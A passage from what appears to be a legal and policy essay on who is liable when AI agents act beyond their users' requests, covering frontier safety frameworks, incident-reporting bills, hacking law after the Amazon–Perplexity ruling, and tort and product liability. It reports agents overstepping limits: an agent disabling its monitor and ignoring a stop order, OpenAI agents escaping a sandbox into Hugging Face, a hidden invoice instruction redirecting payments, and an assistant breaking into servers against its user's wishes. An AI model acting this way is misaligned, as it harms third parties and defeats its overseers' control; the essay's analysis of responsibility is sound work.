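3. An agent that maintains the network's software secretly disables its monitor, ignores an order to stop and moves money on its own initiative.
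4. A stranger hides instructions in an invoice. The treasurer's agent reads them and sends the stranger money, using only payments that the treasurer may make.

| Case | Uplift to a harmful user | Harm that no user directs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's obedient agent | Counts | Does not count |
| Engineer's agent with a found password | Zero, because nobody meant harm | Doubtful, because the agent hid nothing and did not resist control |
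| Agent that disables its monitor | Zero | Counts |
| Treasurer's agent with a hidden instruction | Doubtful, because the stranger gained access and not skill | Doubtful, because someone did direct it |

Companies apply their thresholds to models, not individual incidents, so the engineer's case is less neglected than it appears in the table. Finding and using a stray password is a hacking skill, and a test of cyber uplift might well detect it. But the usual safeguards against misuse are to refuse harmful requests and ban the accounts that send them, and the engineer's request was innocent. Monitoring the agent's actions or keeping passwords out of log files would have a better chance of preventing the damage.

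The treasurer's case is harder to fit into these frameworks. Any agent that does accounts can send a payment, so a model well below every capability threshold could still cause this loss. The danger comes from what the treasurer connected the agent to. Anthropic's threshold for harm that no user directs is unusual in depending partly on a system's access, but it also requires a capacity for subterfuge, which this agent didn't need.

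OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Real cases are usually much smaller. If a company lost its customer database, the damage would be far below that threshold, whether a user or an agent caused the loss.

### Limits on autonomous operation

Osogami proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement, which avoids having to decide whether the user or the agent was at fault. Existing rules often use the computing power spent on training a model as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But much of an agent's ability to plan comes from computation done while it is running. That computation is hard to count, because it is unclear what one run includes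 when several people run copies of the same agent in parallel or an agent reuses results from an earlier run. Dangerous outcomes are also hard to rule out directly, because nobody can fully observe the state of something as open-ended as the internet. An agent's own actions are much easier to record.

One objection is that a long sequence of actions can be harmless. An agent that checks a price once a minute takes 525,600 actions in a year. Osogami partly answers this by suggesting that a sequence may count as low risk if it is similar enough to one that experience has shown to be safe. The price checker would probably qualify, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as similar. An agent that reads half a million different pages, for example, gives strangers many more chances to plant instructions than one that reads the same page half a million times.

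A limit would also be fairly easy to get around. If each agent could take 100 actions, 700 agents sharing their results could take 70,000. And if any human approval restarts the count, a user who approves nearly every prompt would let an agent run almost indefinitely. Of the four cases, a limit might interrupt the fraudster's agent, which needs many steps, but the treasurer's agent could send a ruinous payment in a single step. The length of a run seems most useful as one reason to look more closely at an agent, alongside what it has access to and whether anyone can undo its actions.

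### Which incidents a company must report

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Laws on reporting incidents differ from thresholds because they apply to events that have already happened.

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers of the most powerful models must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but need not tell the public. KQED reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running in July. On that account, the Hugging Face intrusion would not have been reportable even without the testing exclusion, because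 nobody is known to have been hurt.

Without a duty to report incidents, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal, including six further incidents on 16 September, when it was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Another company could presumably have kept similar incidents private.

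A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would cast a wider net. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It was still a proposal on 6 August, when Lieu said Congress needed to pass it this year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill* (2026)). The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to shut the system down, and to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. There are four kinds:

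- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

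The rule on deaths and damage could cover all four payments cases, because the AI company presumably did not intend any of the losses, even where a fraudster did. Investigators would not have to classify the harm as misuse or misalignment first.

The loss-of-control rule sets no minimum level of damage, and it is very broad if read literally. If a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one in 100,000, the company would have to report 100 incidents a day. The bill's examples, such as subverting a monitor or disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, are more serious, but they do not limit the definition. A sensible rule would probably cover only conduct of that kind.

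The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an event identical to the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore not appear to trigger the government's emergency powers. The same exclusion applies to the duty to report. Yet Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the intrusion as a reason for the bill and says the bill addresses the problems the intrusion caused.

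A regulator might avoid that result by arguing that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out of the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the whole run was a test wherever the agents went.

Excluding testing makes sense because developers should look for dangerous behaviour, and a duty to report every failure found in a sealed environment would discourage them. That reason no longer applies once the harm reaches someone who never agreed to take part. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by excluding only conduct that stays within the test environment and any outside systems whose owners have consented.

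## Who accesses a computer when an agent does

A court applying an anti-hacking law must first decide who accessed the computer, whereas a reporting law requires a company to disclose what its agent did. In August 2026, an American appeals court decided that a shopper who sends an AI assistant to Amazon's website is the one accessing Amazon's computers. This is close to a legal form of the equivalence claim, because it treats the agent's act as the user's own. The ruling makes sense for a shopper who wanted the goods, but it is much harder to apply to the agents that entered Hugging Face though nobody wanted them to.

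### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. The provision most relevant to agents applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access they have, and obtains information. "Whoever" means a person, which can be a company. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the CFAA, and victims can sue. For a claim like Amazon's, victims must show at least $5,000 in damage, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

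The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had broken department policy by searching a database for a licence plate in return for payment. The Court held that he did not exceed his authorised access, because he was entitled to run the search and the policy restricted only its purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits parts of a computer, such as restricted files or folders. Someone entitled to open a file therefore stays within A, the set of permitted actions, even if they open it for a bad reason.

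*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that acted for users. Facebook users had given their passwords to Power, a rival service that offered to bring their social media accounts together in one place. Power carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose region includes California, held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused, because Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

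### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity AI makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the work goes in a loop:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with what the customer asked for.
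3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, for example by pressing a button, and the browser contacts Amazon again.

The customer chooses the goal, and Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. Only the browser ever communicates with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. It later sent a formal demand to stop and tried to block the Assistant, which worked at first. A website can often recognise a browser by its user-agent string, a line of text that the browser sends with each request. According to a timeline by HaystackID, a legal data company, Amazon alleges that Comet sent the string for Google's Chrome browser and so did not identify its agent. Perplexity answered the demand with a blog post titled "Bullying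 Is Not Innovation". Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while a case is under way. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she reasoned that Perplexity had its customers' permission to enter their accounts but that Amazon had withdrawn its own permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that case to AI agents before. The order would have kept Perplexity's agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and made Perplexity destroy the data it had obtained there.

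The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days, heard the appeal in June and set it aside on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit continues before Chesney. The appeals court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims.

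### The appeal court's reasoning

The three judges began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA. In the extract from their opinion quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, they reasoned that the law concerns access by a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore could not break the CFAA by itself.

Perplexity could be the one accessing a computer, since "whoever" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act includes companies. The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. They followed *Van Buren*, which defines access as entering a computer system or part of one. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant". They did not count Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending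 back instructions as entry by itself.

The judges did not overrule *Power Ventures*. They said that the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly analysed authorisation. They also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which the court had declined to treat a browser extension as accessing Meta's servers. The extension collected data already sent to the user's computer. Comet's Assistant does far more than the extension did, but in both cases the software maker's own servers did not connect to the website.

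Because the CFAA is a criminal law, the judges resolved any ambiguity in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. They also worried that if Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to buy toilet paper might be guilty of helping, which they doubted Congress had wanted. They found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract. According to HaystackID, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the security risks the company described.

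In their ruling, the judges did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

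This reasoning doesn't support the ability or choice version of the equivalence claim. The judges decided whose act the access was, and a person can be the one acting even when a tool makes the act faster, easier or more damaging than they expected. The ruling could even make users worse off. Techdirt argues that it shifts liability rather than removing it, because website owners who dislike agents now know to pursue the agents' users. A customer whose agent did something unwelcome on Amazon might then be the obvious person to blame.

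### Amazon's side

Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon compared it to an efficient human shopper acting independently under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Amazon's comparison seems to describe the technology better, because a browser that fills in an address only copies text the customer already supplied, while Perplexity's servers determine which page to open and which button to press.

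Direct contact between computers is also a doubtful test of who accessed a system. Hackers often work through a stranger's hijacked computer, so their own machines never contact the victim's, yet nobody would say the stranger had accessed the victim's system. Comet's case differs mainly in that the computer's owner asked for the shopping. The judges mentioned both the customer's request and the route of the messages, and the request seems the better reason for their decision.

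Amazon had a further argument under the Californian law, which defines access more broadly than the CFAA does. The judges acknowledged that this law concerns the person "accessing or causing the access", and a company that chooses each click arguably causes the requests that follow. They nevertheless held that the two claims must succeed or fail together.

Amazon also had good reason to want agents to identify themselves. A shop that knows an agent is visiting can take precautions against hidden instructions and heavy traffic, but it can't do so if the agent looks like an ordinary Chrome user. Amazon objected to this lack of disclosure and to Perplexity sending sensitive data to its own servers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" in its request for reconsideration, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants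 Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

The dispute over how Comet identified itself might still change the outcome. *When the machine gets you in trouble* (internetcases, 2026) compares two copyright cases about automated systems. In *Netcom* (1995), an operator's machines automatically copied material that users posted to discussion groups, and the court did not treat the operator as the one copying. In *Aereo* (2014), subscribers pressed a button to watch television programmes, yet the Supreme Court held that the company was performing them. The article suggests that the cases differed in purpose, since Aereo had built its system around the act that made it liable. If Perplexity changed Comet's user-agent string specifically to get past Amazon's block, its position would be closer to Aereo's. The judges did not resolve that factual dispute.

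Still, the CFAA is a blunt way to protect Amazon's interest. If a website's objection were enough to make access by a welcome customer's software unauthorised, any company could in effect write its own criminal law. Amazon can instead close a customer's account or sue for breach of contract. In an earlier dispute, the Ninth Circuit held that copying LinkedIn's public pages was not access without authorisation, but the trial court later found a breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

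Relying on contract also has problems. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says that people might have to check each site's rules before visiting it. But he also asks why the law should not support a preference that Amazon expressed so clearly, and he expects no easy answer.

### Where the software runs

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, accepts the result but objects that it depends on where the software runs. Comet works through the customer's computer, while OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses its own virtual computer. If a customer asked both to buy the same toilet paper, Amazon would receive much the same order, but only Comet would clearly benefit from the ruling. Ropes & Gray already tells developers that they are less likely to face legal trouble if the user's device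 remains the point of contact. A provider could therefore reduce its legal risk by moving its software to the user's device, without changing what the agent does.

Where the software runs does matter for security. A provider that logs in from its own machines may hold many customers' credentials, and a thief who broke in could use them all, as happened with the tokens stolen from Drift. This is a good reason to regulate how providers store credentials, but it has little to do with who wanted the purchase.

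Wu would have courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorisation, wherever the software runs. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular access for its own ends. The idea comes from the law on human agents, under which delegated authority covers only what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. If a shopping agent bought the toilet paper a customer ordered and then copied the customer's whole order history so that its provider could study Amazon's prices, the customer's authorisation would cover only the purchase.

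On the facts found so far, Wu thinks Perplexity keeps the presumption, because it sends data to its servers only to carry out the customer's requests. Wu thinks the disguise doesn't change this, because Amazon's block was aimed at the customer's choice of software and the customer's login still worked. The argument about the disguise is less secure. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers limit access or written policies can too. A block that detects a program and denies it access is a technical barrier, and it looks more like a closed gate than the sergeant's department policy did.

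The exception may also be difficult to enforce, because a website's operator cannot see what the user asked for. Wu replies that the agent's requests reach the website's servers, where engineers can examine them, and that a lawsuit can uncover the rest. That would work for the copied order history, because copying it requires extra requests. But a provider could take a screenshot to complete a purchase and later use it to train a model, without sending Amazon another request.

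The presumption also gives an agent no more permission than its user has. If the shop assistant from the earlier example opened a neighbour's invoice, it would be acting without authorisation, because the customer has no right to see that invoice. The customer would avoid liability under the CFAA only because they had not intended the assistant to open it.

### When nobody chose the access

Intent causes little difficulty when a criminal tells an agent what to attack. The data thieves in Anthropic's threat report chose to break into other people's systems, and calling their agents tools rightly places the responsibility on them. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), published just before the appeal ruling, the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat such an agent as the instrument of the person who gave the order.

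Liability is harder to judge when the instructions are vague. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a competitor's order history without mentioning hacking, and the agent breaks in to get it. Alston & Bird thinks a court might ask how foreseeable the break-in was. The court could also consider wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding it out. A customer who told the agent "don't tell me how you got it" would be in a worse position than one who thought the history was public. The conversation with the agent would be important evidence, and HaystackID points out that such records may be on the provider's servers, where the customer has little control over them.

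OpenAI's agents went beyond even a vague instruction when they entered Hugging Face. If the agents are tools, they cannot be the "whoever" in the CFAA, the main American law against unauthorised access. OpenAI can be, but it did not intend the access. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Voss (2026) concludes that "there is nobody to charge". The law may therefore not apply to one of the clearest cases of unauthorised access.

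One way to fill the gap is to find the intent in the model. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* says the models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose. It cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that legal intent should depend on how a system functions, without any theory of its mind. Voss objects that charging the model would mean treating it as a person, and the appeal court has since said that an agent like Comet's is not a person. Voss likes Gervais and Nay's proposal to attribute an AI system's acts to the people behind it, but does not find it in current law. The older rule about ordering a dog to attack someone doesn't help either, because it applies only if the owner wanted the attack. The article says OpenAI has a very good case that it is not criminally responsible.

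Other lawyers see more risk for OpenAI. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could fall under the CFAA's recklessness provision. But that provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. As Voss also notes, the access itself must be intentional.

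The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction under the CFAA. In a 2021 case, a court allowed a claim that Porsche had damaged a car's system with a remote software update. Neither case required an intent to cause damage, but Morris had written a program that spread to other machines and Porsche had sent the update to the car, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

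A prosecutor might have more success arguing wilful blindness. Alston & Bird says that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could count as evidence of intent, and OpenAI's own account describes both. OpenAI had helped write the paper that introduced ExploitGym. Voss reports that in the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 obtained 210 of the secret codes, but 90 did not count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI therefore knew that its models strayed from their instructions. This is good evidence of carelessness, but wilful blindness would require that OpenAI suspected its agents were entering other people's systems and avoided checking.

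Anthropic's position is slightly different because its instructions set no limits on where its models could look. A person who tells an agent to break into anything it can find intends unauthorised access, even if the agent picks the victim. But Anthropic believed that everything its models could reach was a simulation, and someone who thinks they are attacking their own test machine does not intend to enter a stranger's. A company that learned the target was real and let the agent continue would have a much weaker defence.

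The appeal ruling does not protect OpenAI or Anthropic. Techdirt notes that Comet's customer wanted Amazon's site opened, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves, so no outside user could count as the one gaining access. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases involving AI agents. According to Alston & Bird, the order does not expand the CFAA, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

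### British law

The position in Britain appears similar. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) considers how the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply to the same conduct. The basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and OpenAI apparently did not. Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act may be less suited to a company that was merely reckless or negligent in designing, containing or releasing an agent, and asks whether Parliament should make such recklessness or negligence an offence.

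Such an offence would deal with the problem more directly than finding intent in a model or stretching the meaning of access. It would concern what the company did before the agent escaped, such as switching off monitoring or ignoring an alert, and courts have long experience of judging people's carelessness. Parliament would have to draft the offence carefully, since punishing every escape could discourage testing, just as a duty to report every failure could.

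Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That would help prove recklessness if Parliament created the offence. It would help much less under section 1, because a company can foresee that an agent might break into a stranger's computer without intending it to.

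## Who pays for harm an agent causes

A victim who sues for compensation usually does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Civil law is therefore easier to apply than anti-hacking law when an agent does something nobody requested, but the victim still has to connect the loss to a particular person or company.

Suppose an office manager at a small design firm asks an agent to tidy the firm's shared drive. In an old project folder, the agent finds a key to a client's cloud storage, which a contractor left there after uploading some plans. The agent uses the key, mistakes the client's drawings for outdated copies of the firm's own, and deletes them. The client has no backup and spends $400,000 redrawing them.

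The firm had no right to delete the client's files, and nobody there wanted them deleted, so the permission and choice versions of the equivalence claim are false in this case. The ability version is true, because the manager could have found and used the same key.

If the firm had promised to look after the key, the client could sue for breach of contract. But it could not enforce anything the agent's provider had promised the firm. As IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) explains, only the parties to a contract can ordinarily enforce it. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community.) Without a contract, the client has four main routes:

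| Route | Defendant | What the client must prove | Version of the equivalence claim assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The firm | The deletion was the firm's own act | Choice: the agent does what its user chose |
| Vicarious liability | The firm | Someone the firm answers for committed a wrong within the scope of the job | A loose form of permission: the act belongs to the work the firm assigned |
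| Negligence | The firm, the provider or both | The defendant owed the client a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss | None: the question is whether the defendant should have expected the agent to go beyond its task |
| Product liability | The provider, and perhaps the model's developer | A defect in the agent caused a kind of loss that the law covers | None: the agent is a separate source of danger |

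### The agent as instrument or employee

Treating the agent as an instrument works best when the agent does what someone told it to do. The law can then "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instruction, according to IMDA's working group. The same idea helps with contracts. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes an American statute that lets software form a valid contract if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts still have to decide when an action meets that condition.

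The manager never told the agent to touch the client's storage, so a court would have to find the firm's choice in something other than the manager's instructions. The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how difficult this can be. After a technical fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse them, arguing that the other side had known of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and let the deals stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader would have recognised the deals as an error.

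Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas nobody writes an agent's steps in advance. A court that examined the programmer's state of mind might find that the programmer never thought about client files. The dissenting judge's test would be easier to apply, because anyone could see that deleting the drawings was a mistake, but recognizing the mistake would not make the deletion the firm's act.

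Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the conduct. If a human assistant had deleted the drawings, the client would argue that clearing out files was part of the assistant's job. The firm would reply that tidying its own drive did not include entering another company's storage. American courts distinguish a detour, which is a minor departure from the job, from a frolic, which is a major one. The employer still pays for harm caused on a detour, but not on a frolic. The assistant would still have been trying to do the job, so this looks more like a detour.

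A client harmed by a firm's AI agent would have difficulty holding the firm vicariously liable. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed, and software is not a legal person that can commit one. The client could ask the court to treat the agent as if it were an employee, but that would extend the law. The firm's manager is an employee, so the firm must pay if the manager was careless, but the client would have to prove carelessness, as in an ordinary negligence claim.

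### Carelessness and foresight

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A defendant who leaves out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the firm could have searched its drive for stray keys for $300. If there was a 1 in 500 chance that the agent would otherwise find a key and do $400,000 of damage with it, the expected loss was $800 and the firm should have paid for the search. If the chance was 1 in 5,000, the expected loss was $80 and skipping the search was reasonable. The result depends on how often agents do such things, and good figures are scarce.

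The provider could have taken a different precaution, such as making the agent ask before using a credential its user had not supplied. One change to the software would protect every customer, so the cost per customer would probably be small. In that respect, the client has a better case against the provider than against the firm. But the provider may never have heard of the client, and IMDA's group doubted whether the two would be close enough in law for a duty of care. If they were, the provider might owe a duty to everyone.

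Neither defendant would need to have foreseen the whole chain of events to be held liable, though both would probably say that nobody could have predicted it. The same group distinguishes the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happens, and notes that the law generally does not require anyone to foresee the manner. A firm that lets an agent delete files can foresee that someone might lose files, even if it does not foresee a contractor's forgotten key. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, makes a similar argument about personal injuries, that excusing a developer because the path to the harm was novel or obscure puts responsibility in the wrong place. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also disputes that an AI system's unpredictability defeats proof of causation.

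This seems right, but much depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Lost files" was easy to foresee, while "lost files at a company that had no dealings with the agent" was harder to foresee. Some members of the Singapore group would say that everyone now knows agents act unpredictably, so anyone who uses one accepts the risk. By that reasoning, almost any harm an agent causes would count as foreseeable.

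California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators passed it as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The section expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the shared-drive case, the firm could still argue that no careful firm would have expected the agent to look for keys.

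*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Jones Walker calls it narrow and points out that it does not create strict liability (liability without fault). Jones Walker's description is closer to the text. The law stops a company from blaming its software, but it does not attribute the software's act to the company, and the client would still have to prove its case.

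Proof may be the client's biggest difficulty. The firm and the provider hold the records, and either can blame the other, the model's developer or the client. Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a machine-learning system. Others thought courts could handle such cases because they often divide blame when the evidence is incomplete. If a court put 50% of the fault on the provider, 30% on the firm and 20% on the client for keeping no backup and leaving an old key active, the client would recover at most $320,000.

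### A defective agent

Under product liability, the client would not have to show that the provider was careless. It would argue instead that an agent is defective if it uses any key it finds without asking. Whether the client could make that argument depends heavily on where it sued. Singapore's product liability rules cover only narrow categories, and IMDA says they do not extend to losses from AI. In the United States, the rules vary by state, and it is often unclear whether software counts as a product.

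The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), one of the directive's introductory recitals says that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. The directive will apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many descriptions still give the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected on 7 May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line, and the 1985 directive will continue to govern products already on sale.

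Even so, the directive would not help the client, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. If the key had opened the contractor's private account and the agent had deleted family photographs, the contractor could claim against the provider. The contractor could also claim against the model's developer if a defect in the model had made the agent defective.

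The contractor would have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. It must also presume one if an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the contractor may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider could rebut any of these presumptions.

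The provider could not rely on a disclaimer or use the firm's storage of the key on its drive as a reason to pay less. It might pay less because the contractor had left the key there. It could escape liability altogether by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict that defence. The defence will be hard to argue for stray keys now that PocketOS and OpenAI have published accounts of agents using them.

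The directive covers data that an agent destroys or corrupts, but its list of damage does not include data that an agent only reveals. If the agent had published the photographs, the contractor would probably have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

### When everyone took reasonable care

IMDA's group considered a case similar to the shared-drive example. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y and tells it, with every new task, to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs a document with her details, but the company hosting it, Z, is down for maintenance. The assistant breaks into Z's servers, which prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents. Some of those people then lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the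 assistant judged the break-in to be high-impact but concluded that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

It is hard to say what Alice should have done differently. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and recognised that watching the assistant constantly would be a heavy burden. The browser tool worked as its maker intended, and Z had taken the usual security measures. Company Y and the model's developer should have tested how reliably the assistant followed instructions, added safeguards and disclosed the remaining risks. But they might have done all of that and still not prevented the break-in. In that case, a negligence claim would fail, and Z and the people whose documents leaked would bear their own losses.

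The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also suggests that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The usual alternative is strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English courts held a reservoir's owner liable without proof of carelessness after water from it burst into a neighbour's mine. Some of the Singapore group saw a useful analogy with an agent that gets out of control, but others were reluctant to class agents as dangerous things.

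Some agents are more dangerous than others. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares them to canines ranging from a Pomeranian to a wolf. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does, while a pet's owner usually pays only if they were careless or knew the animal was dangerous. The agents in OpenAI's hacking tests, which ran with safeguards switched off, fit the wild animal category fairly well. The agent on the shared drive is harder to place, because the same model may be able to both sort files and break into servers.

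Strict liability would spare Z from tracing the fault through several companies. One option the group discussed is to make a single company pay the victim first and then recover the others' shares. In the shared-drive case, the provider might pay the client the full $400,000 and then recover 30%, or $120,000, from the firm.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for every accident, so it saves money by having fewer. This weakens the objection that strict liability treats companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. A more serious worry is that losses from an agent can spread without any clear limit, which might keep small providers out of the market. The group discussed capping the amount a company must pay or applying the rule only to high-risk uses.

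Most of the group thought the common law could handle many cases involving agents, and the paper recommends no particular policy. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta, though the paper says their views are not those of their employers.

### Rulings and pending claims

A search found no court rulings on civil liability for an agent's unrequested act as of early December 2026. The closest decisions concern what AI systems have written. In June 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google after its AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026). Earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own promises. Jones Walker cautions that the case was a simple dispute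 over misleading a customer and that the ruling does not bind American courts.

Neither decision would help the client much. A chatbot that gives a customer a wrong answer is still doing the job its company assigned it, but nobody had assigned the agent on the shared drive any work in the client's storage.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion may produce a more relevant ruling. On 29 September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the group also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. The first argument resembles vicarious liability and the second resembles negligence. If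 the court accepted only the second, the ruling would offer little guidance on the liability of a company that had no warning.

In November, four organisations filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The organisations want an injunction, so even a complete victory would probably not decide who compensates the victims.

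### Whether a user should answer for an agent as for staff

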